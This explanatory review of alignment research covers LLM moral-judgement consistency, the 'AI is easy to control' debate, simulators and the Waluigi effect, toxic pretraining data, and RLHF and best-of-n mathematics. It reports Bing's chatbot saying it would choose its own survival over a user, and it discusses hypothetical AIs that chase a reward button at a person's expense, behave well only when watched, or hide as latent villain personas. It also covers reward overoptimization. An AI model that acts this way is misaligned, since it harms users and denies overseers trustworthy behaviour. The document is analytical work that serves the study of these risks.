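*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reworded a fifth of its moral dilemmas in two ways each, without changing their meaning, and tested models including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max. In 50 to 75% of these dilemmas, depending on the model, the most common answer stayed at the same point on the scale across all three wordings. Each model ranked the dilemmas in nearly the same order across wordings, with a rank correlation of at least 0.87. These models are fairly consistent about which positions they favour more strongly, but their exact ratings depend on the phrasing. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that inducing an emotion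 through the prompt could also reverse up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements, although more capable models were less susceptible.

A more demanding question is whether a model weighs moral considerations against each other consistently. If it judges that cruelty is worse than betrayal and that betrayal is worse than desecrating a shrine, it should also judge cruelty worse than desecration. Otherwise no ranking of wrongs could explain its choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama. They tested each model on six sets of wrongs, from more to less severe, and presented each set in two orders, for 60 tests in all.

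In 36 of the 60, a single ranking fitted the model's choices if the model had to favour the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time. With a threshold of 90%, a single ranking fitted in only 8. Reversing which wrong came first changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, this reversal alone moved physical harm from worst to second-least bad in Grok's ranking.

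Averaging each model's answers hid this instability. When Wasson and her colleagues pooled the answers, four of the five models seemed to have a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking did not match the ranking from any individual test. Studies like Dillion's also rely on averages, so they could hide the same instability.

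This is limited evidence against the models, for two reasons. Wasson and her colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and read each choice from the probabilities of the first token, but models that reason before answering sometimes reach different conclusions. People's moral answers also change with the order of the options. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 tests.

Models can also match people's moral verdicts while misjudging the motives people see behind an act. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a physician who discovers a colleague's fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models reproduced the broad pattern of human ratings of the physician's character, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 in the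 main comparison. But people rated whistleblowers and silent physicians about equally on the wish to help others (a difference of −0.01 on a six-point scale), whereas every model rated whistleblowers higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also suspected whistleblowers of more hostility towards the colleague, and the models mostly did not.

People approve of whistleblowers but don't entirely trust them, and the models' answers reflected little of that distrust. Wu and Dreher can't tell whether this gap comes from the training text, from post-training or from how the models use rating scales. Post-training seems a plausible contributor, since it rewards answers that sound generous.

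### Centaur

Moral ratings are a narrow sample of human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict what people do in psychology experiments generally. They rewrote as text 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices, many in gambling, memory and learning tasks. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on this text to produce a model called Centaur, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss but counting it only where a participant had made a choice. The new weights added 0.15% to the model's size.

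For participants it had never seen, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks and 0.58 for the original Llama. Those losses correspond to giving the participant's actual choice a typical probability of 64%, 57% and 56%. The Llama result is the most relevant to pretraining because Llama was a text predictor with no special training on these experiments. It came close to specialised theories of human decision-making using only the participant's earlier choices.

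Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from its training data. It beat both alternatives when a familiar task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, and when a third option was added to a two-option gambling task. On logical reasoning, which Binz and his colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data, its loss was 1.65 nats, compared with 1.92 for Llama. In economic games it predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and artificial players only 35% of the time, so it had learned something specific to people.

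Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well, but they dispute what follows from that. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur has none of the limits of a human mind and so can behave in ways no person would. They also argue that its tests were too easy and that nobody knows how to derive a psychological theory from it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also examines the inference from matching human behaviour to sharing its causes.

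Schröder and her colleagues included Centaur among their four models. On the reworded moral items, its ratings moved by 1.25 points, barely more than Llama's 1.18, and its correlation with human ratings was slightly lower than Llama's. Training on ten million human choices apparently did not improve its grasp of how the rewording changed the items' moral meaning.

### "AI is easy to control"

Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, made the best-known optimistic argument from this kind of evidence in *AI is easy to control* (2023), where they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argue that human values can't be very complicated, because almost everyone in a society shares them and children pick them up within a few years. These values also appear throughout the training data. They conclude that a model should learn them well before it could carry out a dangerous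 plan, and that a model that is already moral will try to stay moral as it becomes more powerful.

Soares replied that they had confused an AI that can work out what humans want with one that cares. Pope answered that this missed the essay's point, which was about which features of the world a model comes to base its decisions on. A concept that is common, useful and quick to learn should also be easy for training to connect to the model's decisions, so training should connect "this would hurt someone" to those decisions before it produces some stranger goal.

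The comparison with children is the weakest part of this argument. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* describes a hypothetical alien child born with a drive to sort pebbles. Rewards could teach the child our language without removing that drive. Human children start with drives that favour their society's values, so how quickly they learn those values is little evidence of how a mind without those drives would learn them.

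Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes the same point in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He suspects the human drives related to compassion would take only hundreds of lines of code to write down, but nobody knows what they are. His main objection is that Pope and Belrose's essay applies only to AI whose training resembles that of today's language models. He expects the most powerful systems to learn more as brains do, and he thinks the evidence from language models is worthless for those systems. If he is wrong about that, he finds much of the essay's optimism plausible, though he says the same of more pessimistic accounts.

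Byrnes also notes that nothing in a base model's code distinguishes expecting the next token to be "sorry" from wanting it to be "sorry". If the model predicts that the writer will apologise, it writes the apology. This supports Pope and Belrose, at least for base models. A person can know what a kind neighbour would do and still do something else, because knowledge and motivation are at least partly separate in people. A base model's knowledge of kind people guides what it writes whenever the text so far suggests a kind writer, and it has no other goal that could interfere, though reinforcement learning can give it one.

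### Barnett's narrower claim

Barnett argues that MIRI had thought two tasks would be hard: specifying what humans value about as well as an ordinary person could, and getting an AI to pursue it. He thinks GPT-4 largely did the first, though he doesn't argue that it cares about people. When someone describes an outcome and asks whether the outcome is good, GPT-4 usually gives a sensible answer. It also follows instructions as people mean them, so nobody should expect it to flood the room when asked to fill a cauldron.

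Barnett emphasizes that people can use this knowledge. An AI's perfect understanding of human values would be no help if the AI stayed silent or lied about them. But anyone can ask GPT-4 for its judgements, and in principle engineers could use them as another system's measure of success, leaving only the second task.

Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty MIRI had always meant was getting values into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. He had argued in *AGI Ruin* that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. His colleagues add that an AI can be just as good at astronomy or economics without caring about people's welfare, so someone has to aim directly at making it care.

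Barnett seems to be right on the historical question. In a 2017 talk, Soares treated choosing the objective and making the system pursue it as separate problems, and said that most of the critical work lay in these two. The broom in *Fantasia* tries hard to do exactly what Mickey said, and it fails because his instructions didn't fully specify what he wanted. Language models have made that kind of failure much less likely in everyday tasks.

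It is less clear whether this makes powerful AI safer. If engineers used a model's moral judgements as the target for a system that searches through millions of plans, the search would tend to find plans that the model overrates. The judgements in Wasson's tests often changed with the order of the options, and a system optimized to score well could exploit that. Barnett could fairly answer that human judges have the same weakness, and that he claimed only human-level accuracy.

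Soares doubts that an AI would acquire human motives through imitation, even if it learned to think like a human. He imagines training an AI on a complete record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts until it could think just as he did. It might then notice that it isn't human and ask, as von Neumann might have in its place, what it wants and whether that has much in common with what humans want. The same habits of thought could lead to different conclusions in a mind with different motives. This argument assumes that the AI has motives other than those in the record, which Pope and Belrose dispute.

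### Telling knowledge from motivation

*Safe AI and moral AI* proposes a condition called guidance, under which an AI should be very unlikely to do anything its own moral model strongly disfavours. Testing this requires measuring both what a system judges to be wrong and what that same system does when a wrong act would be advantageous. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, cites work in which models' decisions diverged from their stated moral positions. Such a gap could mean that the model doesn't care, or that its judgement was unstable to begin with. A good test would therefore use only acts that the model condemns however the question is worded.

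In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Sam Marks, who later co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, described a case that more clearly separates learning human values from adopting them. An AI knows that its human overseers press a thumbs-up button when they are happy with it. During training, the button press and the happiness always occur together, so the AI could come to value either one. Marks thinks both goals are about equally simple for a system that understands its situation, so the ease of learning human values doesn't determine which one the AI adopts.

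Researchers could test whether an AI cares more about a person's welfare or about getting the button pressed by giving it a way to get the button pressed that leaves the person worse off. If the AI can explain exactly why the person is worse off and takes the option anyway, it knows what human welfare is but cares more about the button. If it declines, it may care about the person, or it may suspect that somebody is watching. To rule out the second explanation, researchers would need situations in which the AI has good reason to think nobody will find out, with rewards large enough to tempt a system that was only pretending to care.

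Soares would probably not find a pass very reassuring. He compares such reassurance to training squirrels to reproduce, seeing that they do it well, and concluding that smarter squirrels would never invent birth control. On his view, present systems should mostly behave well because they aren't yet capable enough for their real motives to make them behave differently. Pope and Belrose also expect good behaviour, so observing it gives little reason to prefer either view. A failure would be more informative, because a model that firmly understood that an act was wrong, but did it whenever it benefited, would be strong evidence against the idea that values learned early come to guide decisions.

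Experiments on a model's internal representations could help show whether its moral knowledge affects its choices. If researchers weakened its representation of harm to people, and it both stopped condemning harmful plans and started choosing them, that representation would be part of how it makes decisions. If only its answers to moral questions changed, its moral knowledge would be separate from whatever determines its choices. Developers can also change what a model reads about good and bad behaviour during pretraining and see whether its later conduct changes, as several groups began to do in 2025.

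## Learning to predict honest and dishonest writers alike, from 2021

Models train on some text written by swindlers, propagandists, and people who were sincerely wrong. A model cannot reach a low loss without predicting their text too. The formula for the loss gives the amount by which the loss would increase if the model failed to do so.

### What ignoring liars would cost

With p for the data and q for the model, the average cross-entropy loss is

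−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q).

Training cannot change the first term on the right, the entropy of the data, so minimising the loss means minimising the second, the KL divergence D(p‖q).

Suppose that one kind of sales letter continues with a lie 10% of the time, and that a model gives lies a probability of one in a million. Its average extra loss is

0.1 log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.999999) = 1.06 nats.

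That is about three times the 0.33 nats of loss that even a perfect model would have, because it can't know which letters will contain lies. If the model gave lies a probability of 5%, the extra loss would fall to 0.02 nats, and at 10% it would be zero. So training strongly penalizes a model that never lies, but only slightly penalizes one that lies half as often as people do.

With the distributions swapped, the divergence for the same model would be only 0.105 nats, because D(q‖p) weights each kind of continuation by how often the model writes it, and this model almost never writes lies. Researchers call the swapped version mode-seeking because a model can keep it low by writing only the most common kinds of text (the modes). It heavily penalizes a model for writing things that people almost never write.

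| | D(data‖model), mass-covering | D(model‖data), mode-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| People lie 10% of the time, the model one time in a million | 1.06 nats | 0.105 nats |
| People lie one time in a million, the model 10% of the time | 0.105 nats | 1.06 nats |

Developers could not easily pretrain on the mode-seeking version, because they would need to know how likely people were to write each text the model generated. They only have a sample of what people wrote.

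### Working out who is writing

A model that gave every letter a 10% chance of containing a lie would still predict badly, because lies cluster in the letters of particular people, who often show other signs of dishonesty.

If one letter in ten comes from a swindler, the odds that a given letter does are 1 to 9. If the sentence "Your returns are guaranteed" is 20 times as likely in a swindler's letter as in an honest one, Bayes' rule raises those odds to 20 to 9 when the sentence appears, which is a probability of 20/29, or 69%. If swindlers go on to demand money today 30% of the time and honest writers 1% of the time, the probability of such a demand rises from about 4% to 21%. A second sentence that is equally strong evidence would raise the probability of a swindler to 98%.

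A network whose predictions come close to the result of this calculation has a lower loss, so training favours any internal mechanism that produces such predictions, even if the network never does the calculation explicitly. In effect, the model infers who is writing and continues the text as that writer would.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates this on a small scale. Andreas invented an encyclopedia in which each article is a list of ten claims by a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of claims, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. The network's output as a whole was inconsistent, but most individual articles were consistent. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second,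 and 36% fitted only the authors who believe everything. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the output fitted that type.

The unit that tracked the mood of Amazon reviewers in OpenAI's 2017 experiment also affected what the network wrote. The network wrote favourable reviews when the researchers fixed the unit at its highest value, and damning ones when they fixed it at its lowest.

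A GPT-3 model did something similar with fictional people. Andreas gave it a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. The model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate when Pat was a physicist, but that the ball would land first when Pat had never seen the demonstration. In the second case, it then explained Pat's mistake. But it also easily lost track of facts about a character. Given a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, the model wrote that she had always made it for them when they were a child.

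### Copying popular mistakes

Many false sentences come from writers who believe them. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a superstition, a conspiracy theory or another misconception. They expected larger models to make fewer ordinary mistakes, such as GPT-3's errors in multiplying large numbers. But a larger model is better at predicting what people write, so it should repeat popular errors more often. Lin and colleagues named these repeated errors imitative falsehoods.

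The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant who could use the internet. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

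The scoring favoured small models to some extent, because it counted irrelevant answers and "no comment" as truthful. Lin and colleagues had also chosen 437 of the questions by trying candidates on the largest GPT-3 model and discarding those it consistently got right, which would make that model look worse than others. But truthfulness also declined with size in a different family of models, which they had not used to choose the questions. And when they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. So imitation probably explains much of the result.

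In a 2022 study by Jason Wei and others, cited in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), truthfulness fell with model size and then rose again in the largest models. Post-training helped more. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions, but much better after RLHF. Lin and her co-authors had predicted roughly this, since they thought fine-tuning more promising than size alone. The test is less informative about current models, partly because the questions have been public since 2021 and may be in the training data.

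Joshi and colleagues argue that post-training helped by shifting the model towards a kind of writer who gets such things right, rather than by teaching it the right answers one at a time. They hypothesize that truthful sources have things in common, such as a formal style and agreement on many facts, so a model learns to represent them as a group, which they call a truthful persona.

They tested the idea on Alpaca, a model with some instruction tuning, by training it further on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, the share of its answers that were truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The questions share almost no facts, so learning, for example, that blood type does not influence personality cannot teach a model that one cold day is weak evidence about the climate. Training on ordinary trivia did not help, so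 the gain did not come from practice at answering questions.

Some of the effect may have come from learning to answer "no", though, which is often right because many TruthfulQA questions assume something false. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that a few hundred examples can make a model generally untruthful is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can make it generally truthful.

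Joshi and his co-authors also trained small networks on equations from invented speakers. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so a symbol might mean addition while some speakers used it for subtraction. In one version, some speakers were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. When a new speaker was truthful, the network predicted truthful answers even for an operator it had never seen that speaker use. In another version, each speaker was right about some operators and wrong about others. With no truthful group to learn from, the network predicted false answers even for the most truthful new speaker.

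In the version with a truthful group, classifiers could extract both the true and the false answer from the network's internal state, whoever was speaking. So learning to predict liars had not erased the true answer. The network seemed to compute both answers and then select the one that fitted the speaker. If so, post-training would only need to change which answer it selects. Joshi and his co-authors acknowledge that a large model's truthful persona could still depend more on style than on truth. If respectable sources all make the same mistake, a model that writes as one of them will probably make it too.

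### Simulators and role play

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling such models simulators, and calling the characters they write simulacra. The proposal compares a model to the laws of physics, which apply equally to a burglar and the police officer chasing him. A single network can likewise write both sides of a quarrel. On this view, goals belong to the characters rather than to the base model. A better predictor does not necessarily write cleverer characters, since predicting a foolish person well means writing foolish things.

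Some people who had used GPT-3 heavily preferred to think of it as an actor that cares only about playing roles. janus objected that such an actor should try to get easier roles, for instance by steering a conversation towards text that is easy to predict. Pretraining does not reward this, because a model's output never changes the text it trains on. Yudkowsky objected to the word "simulator", since predicting a person can take more intelligence than being that person.

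Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, put the idea in more cautious terms. They suggested applying ordinary words such as "believes" and "wants" to the role a chatbot plays, so that people could use them about the chatbot without taking them literally. Unlike a human actor, who usually knows the part in advance, a model starts with many characters that fit the text so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

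They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot may not pick one, and may only give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names something that fits those answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name something else that fits equally well. A model could avoid this by writing the object down in notes hidden from the player, as models that reason before answering can.

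This picture suggests ways to find out why a chatbot has said something false. If it is making things up, its answer will vary when someone generates it several times. If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, it will keep giving the same answer, such as naming the 2018 World Cup winner when asked for the current champions. If it is playing a liar, its story should depend on the listener. A dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. A tester can play both buyers in separate conversations and compare the answers to expose the lie.

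In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this to the training text, in which nearly everyone who says "I" is a person who wants to live, and which also contains many stories about machines that turn on people to save themselves. They do not find this explanation very reassuring, because a chatbot that can send email or move money can cause a user a real loss even if it is only playing the part of a thief.

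They wrote mainly about base models and were unsure how well the picture would apply after reinforcement learning. Others applied it to finished assistants straight away. The blog post *Janus' Simulators* describes ChatGPT as a GPT model simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless and Honest Assistant. Marks and his co-authors later developed a similar view in detail, which they called the persona selection model.

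### The Waluigi argument

If a model infers who is writing from everything it reads, it also treats a description of a good character as just more evidence about the writer. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), Cleo Nardo argued that such descriptions can backfire. In Nardo's example, telling a model that its character has an IQ of 9000 makes the text look like bad fiction, where supposed geniuses often make stupid mistakes. Nardo's main claim was that training a model to have a good property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games.

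Nardo gave several reasons for this. People mostly write rules down where somebody might break them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that its members have been discussing them. Stories tend to give a hero an enemy with the opposite traits. Specifying politeness or honesty also takes a lot of information, but once a model has that information, specifying the opposite takes very little more.

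Nardo also claimed that long conversations would tend to end with the bad character. Suppose the good character is always polite, the bad one is polite half the time and rude otherwise, and the model initially gives each a 50% chance. A single rude reply permanently rules out the good character, but polite replies never rule out the bad one, which may be pretending. The KL divergence has the same asymmetry. With the good character first, it is finite, at log 2 (0.69 nats) per reply, because the bad character could have written everything the good one writes. With the bad character first, it is infinite.

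Readers pointed out a mistake in the step from there to the conclusion. Each polite reply is evidence against the bad character, though not proof, and in this example it doubles the odds in favour of the good one. After ten polite replies, the bad character's probability is 1 in 1,025. The chance that the model is ever rude is 50%, the same as the bad character's starting probability. Nardo replied that this was probably right, and later said that the change to a bad character was not inevitable.

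Another reader defended part of the claim. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account, so if it sees just the last ten replies, the bad character's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025. A rude reply then comes about once in 2,050 replies, and if a bad character stays rude once it has revealed itself, the model never recovers. However, rude replies become much rarer as models read more text at once. With room for 40 replies, one would come about once in two trillion.

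The harder case is a bad character that rarely shows it. If it is rude once in a thousand replies, a hundred polite ones reduce its probability only from 50% to 47.5%. If it waits for a particular phrase, polite replies before that phrase are no evidence against it. The argument then depends on how common such characters are in the training text compared with genuinely good people. Secret traitors are common in novels but not in technical manuals or most customer-service conversations.

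Nardo thought RLHF would fail to remove these characters, because a villain who behaves well under observation receives the same rewards as a good person. One reader replied that equal rewards do not strengthen the villain either. For that, something in training would have to favour the villain over the good character, and Nardo had not shown what. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023) adds that training for a simple trait need not make its opposite easier to bring out if both are already in the data.

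The observational evidence is limited. Nardo cited conversations in which Bing turned hostile and never became friendly again, but these came from a collection of Bing's worst behaviour, which was much less likely to include conversations that stayed pleasant or recovered. A model that can write an honest character can quite plausibly write a dishonest one easily on request, but the evidence that good characters tend to turn bad unprompted is much weaker.

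### Bad writing in the training data

Developers could try to avoid these problems by removing bad writing before pretraining, but a model that has never read abuse is worse at recognising it. Two groups instead tested whether developers could leave such text in and still get a well-behaved model.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used an automatic classifier to score every sentence of the training text for toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language. Software then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence, and a small model with 124 million weights trained on all the text. The markers supplied information about the writer that the model would otherwise have had to infer. When the researchers generated text from the model, they always began with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141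 after ordinary pretraining.

Removing toxic documents reduced toxicity less than the markers did. Adding the markers only after ordinary pretraining was also less effective, even when that later training used 1.6 billion tokens. Korbak and colleagues concluded that it is better to learn good behaviour from the beginning than to learn bad behaviour and then try to unlearn it. But they scored the results with the same classifier that had produced the labels, so some of the thirteenfold improvement may come from fitting that classifier's quirks.

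Korbak's later summary, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), notes two exceptions to the general success of the markers. Filtering gave better results on a programming test, and a method that directly lowers the probability of bad text held up better against prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. It also mentions later work that got good results with markers on only part of the data.

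Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, used no labels in pretraining. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training data. More 4chan generally made the base model more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove.

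The table compares the clean model with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan, on two sets of prompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

| Method of removing toxicity | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
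| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it writes. Researchers find a direction in that activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless text, then shift the activity away from the toxic end. Li and colleagues think this works better after training with 4chan data because the model represents toxicity more distinctly. A network has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so a rare concept may share its direction with unrelated ones, and steering against it damages those too. In a toy network, they found that a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as it became more common in the data. After Olmo was trained with 4chan data, classifiers recognised toxic text from its internal activity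 more accurately, although the average gain was only about one percentage point.

Stronger steering lowered toxicity further but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison should use models with roughly equal loss on that text. The 4chan model with weak steering and the clean model with medium steering had similar losses, at 2.65 and 2.72 nats per token. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (16 compared with 28), but both scored about 20 on Real Toxicity Prompts. The result for training on preferred and rejected answers is more convincing, because toxicity fell much further on both tests at nearly the same loss (2.73 and 2.71).

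The benefit also had limits. Under steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and it rose again beyond that. Without steering, both the clean model and the one trained partly on 4chan gave harmful replies to more than 80% of prompts from an automated attack. Strong steering reduced this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the other. Anyone who can switch the steering off gets the more toxic base model back. Li and his co-authors also cite earlier evidence that post-training tends to bypass a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, and that even well-meant further training can bring the toxic behavior back.

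Both experiments used small models and concerned a fault that is fairly easy to recognise from the text alone. Whether a sentence is a lie, however, depends on the facts and on what its writer knew. A classifier given only the sentence "Your returns are guaranteed" can flag it as suspicious, but can't determine whether the writer is lying. Marking the lies in a pretraining collection would therefore be much harder than marking the insults, and neither experiment tested whether training on more lies makes a model's dishonesty easier to remove.

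## How far training on human feedback moves a model from imitation, 2022 to 2024

Most developers leave the pretraining text largely as it is and change the model's behaviour afterwards, often with RLHF. If RLHF mostly selects among things the model might have written anyway, much of what the model learned in pretraining, good and bad, should survive. The standard method penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and between 2022 and 2024 several groups measured how far models had moved in practice.

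### How InstructGPT learned from comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to each of many other prompts. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairs. From these pairs, a second network, the reward model, learned to give each reply a score r by minimising

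−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Reward model training also uses the cross-entropy loss, but the network predicts which of two replies a person preferred. If one reply scores 1 point higher than the other, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer it, and a 3-point lead raises that to 95%.

Finally, the model wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of those that scored well. From each score, the software subtracted

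β log(π(reply)/π₀(reply)),

where π is the current model, π₀ is the model that had trained on the contractors' answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's replies, the penalty is β times the KL divergence D(π‖π₀). It limits drift from π₀, but it puts no limit on how far π₀ had already moved from the base model.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers, the figure fell to 71%, so a good prompt could achieve part of the improvement. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages, although its training prompts were over 96% English. It had apparently learned something general about following instructions, which would be easier if it had already learned the concept in pretraining.

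The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. During training they prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues say the result reflects the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general.

### What the penalty allows

Without a penalty, the best policy is to give the single highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, training maximises

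J(π) = E[r − β log(π/π₀)],

where E is the average over the replies that the model writes. To find the best π, define a new distribution

π*(reply) = π₀(reply) exp(r/β)/Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀ exp(r/β) over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z, and substituting this into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. At this optimum, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that researchers who treat control as a kind of inference already knew this result.

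Suppose a model gives a good reply to some prompt 10% of the time, this reply scores 1 point more than the others, and β is 0.2. Since exp(1/0.2) is 148, the odds of the good reply rise from 1:9 to 148:9, a probability of 94%. Now suppose the model gives another, equally good reply once in a billion times. Its probability is also multiplied by 148 and divided by Z, which is 15.7, so both replies become only 9.4 times as likely as before, and the rare one still appears only about once in a hundred million times.

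The result depends on which replies earn the extra point, and on β:

| Extra point goes to | β | Common reply (10% before) | Rare reply (one in a billion before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both replies | 0.2 | 94% | 1 in 106 million |
| Both replies | 0.05 | nearly 100% | 1 in 100 million |
| The rare reply only | 0.2 | 10% | 1 in 6.7 million |
| The rare reply only | 0.05 | 6.7% | 33% |

So the formula doesn't guarantee that strange behaviour stays rare. If two replies score equally well, the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change, however weak the penalty. But if only the rare reply scores well and the penalty is weak, it can become common in the ideal result. Actual training is more limited, because the model would have to write about a billion replies before the rare one earned any reward.

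Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and the ideal result is the posterior. The calculation is the same as for the swindler's letter, except that the evidence is now that people would like the reply. On this view, RLHF updates the imitation prior rather than replacing it.

The same reasoning applies to personas. If the starting model is a mixture of characters, RLHF multiplies each character's share by the average of exp(r/β) over the replies that character would write. A villain who always writes what an honest person would write gets the same multiplier as the honest person, so the ratio between them doesn't change. This supports the reader who told Nardo that equal rewards would not strengthen the villain. The result holds for the ideal outcome on a single prompt, but real training changes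 weights that affect every prompt, so it can have side effects that the formula leaves out.

### Choosing the best of several replies

A simpler method needs no reinforcement learning. The model writes n replies, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. To see how far this moves the output from the model's usual replies, let u be a reply's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single random reply, u is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. For the best of n replies, its probability density is n uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence is

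∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. That is 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this common formula is an upper limit on the true divergence. It is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same reply twice. With only two possible replies, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also show that the best of n replies beats a single new reply at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16.

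Picking the best of n sampled replies can make any reply at most n times as likely as before. Picking the best of 16 can make a model's ordinary replies much better on average, but a one-in-a-billion reply remains extremely unlikely.

### When the reward goes too far

A reward model only approximates what people want, and optimising hard against it can make replies worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of collecting many human ratings, they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its judgements. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the large model's score, which they treated as the true score, first rose and then fell.

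If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the true score closely followed

d(a − bd) for the best of n, and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model. They fitted the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. According to these formulas, the gain disappears completely at 4 times the KL divergence of the peak for the best of n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models generally allowed more optimisation before the score fell.

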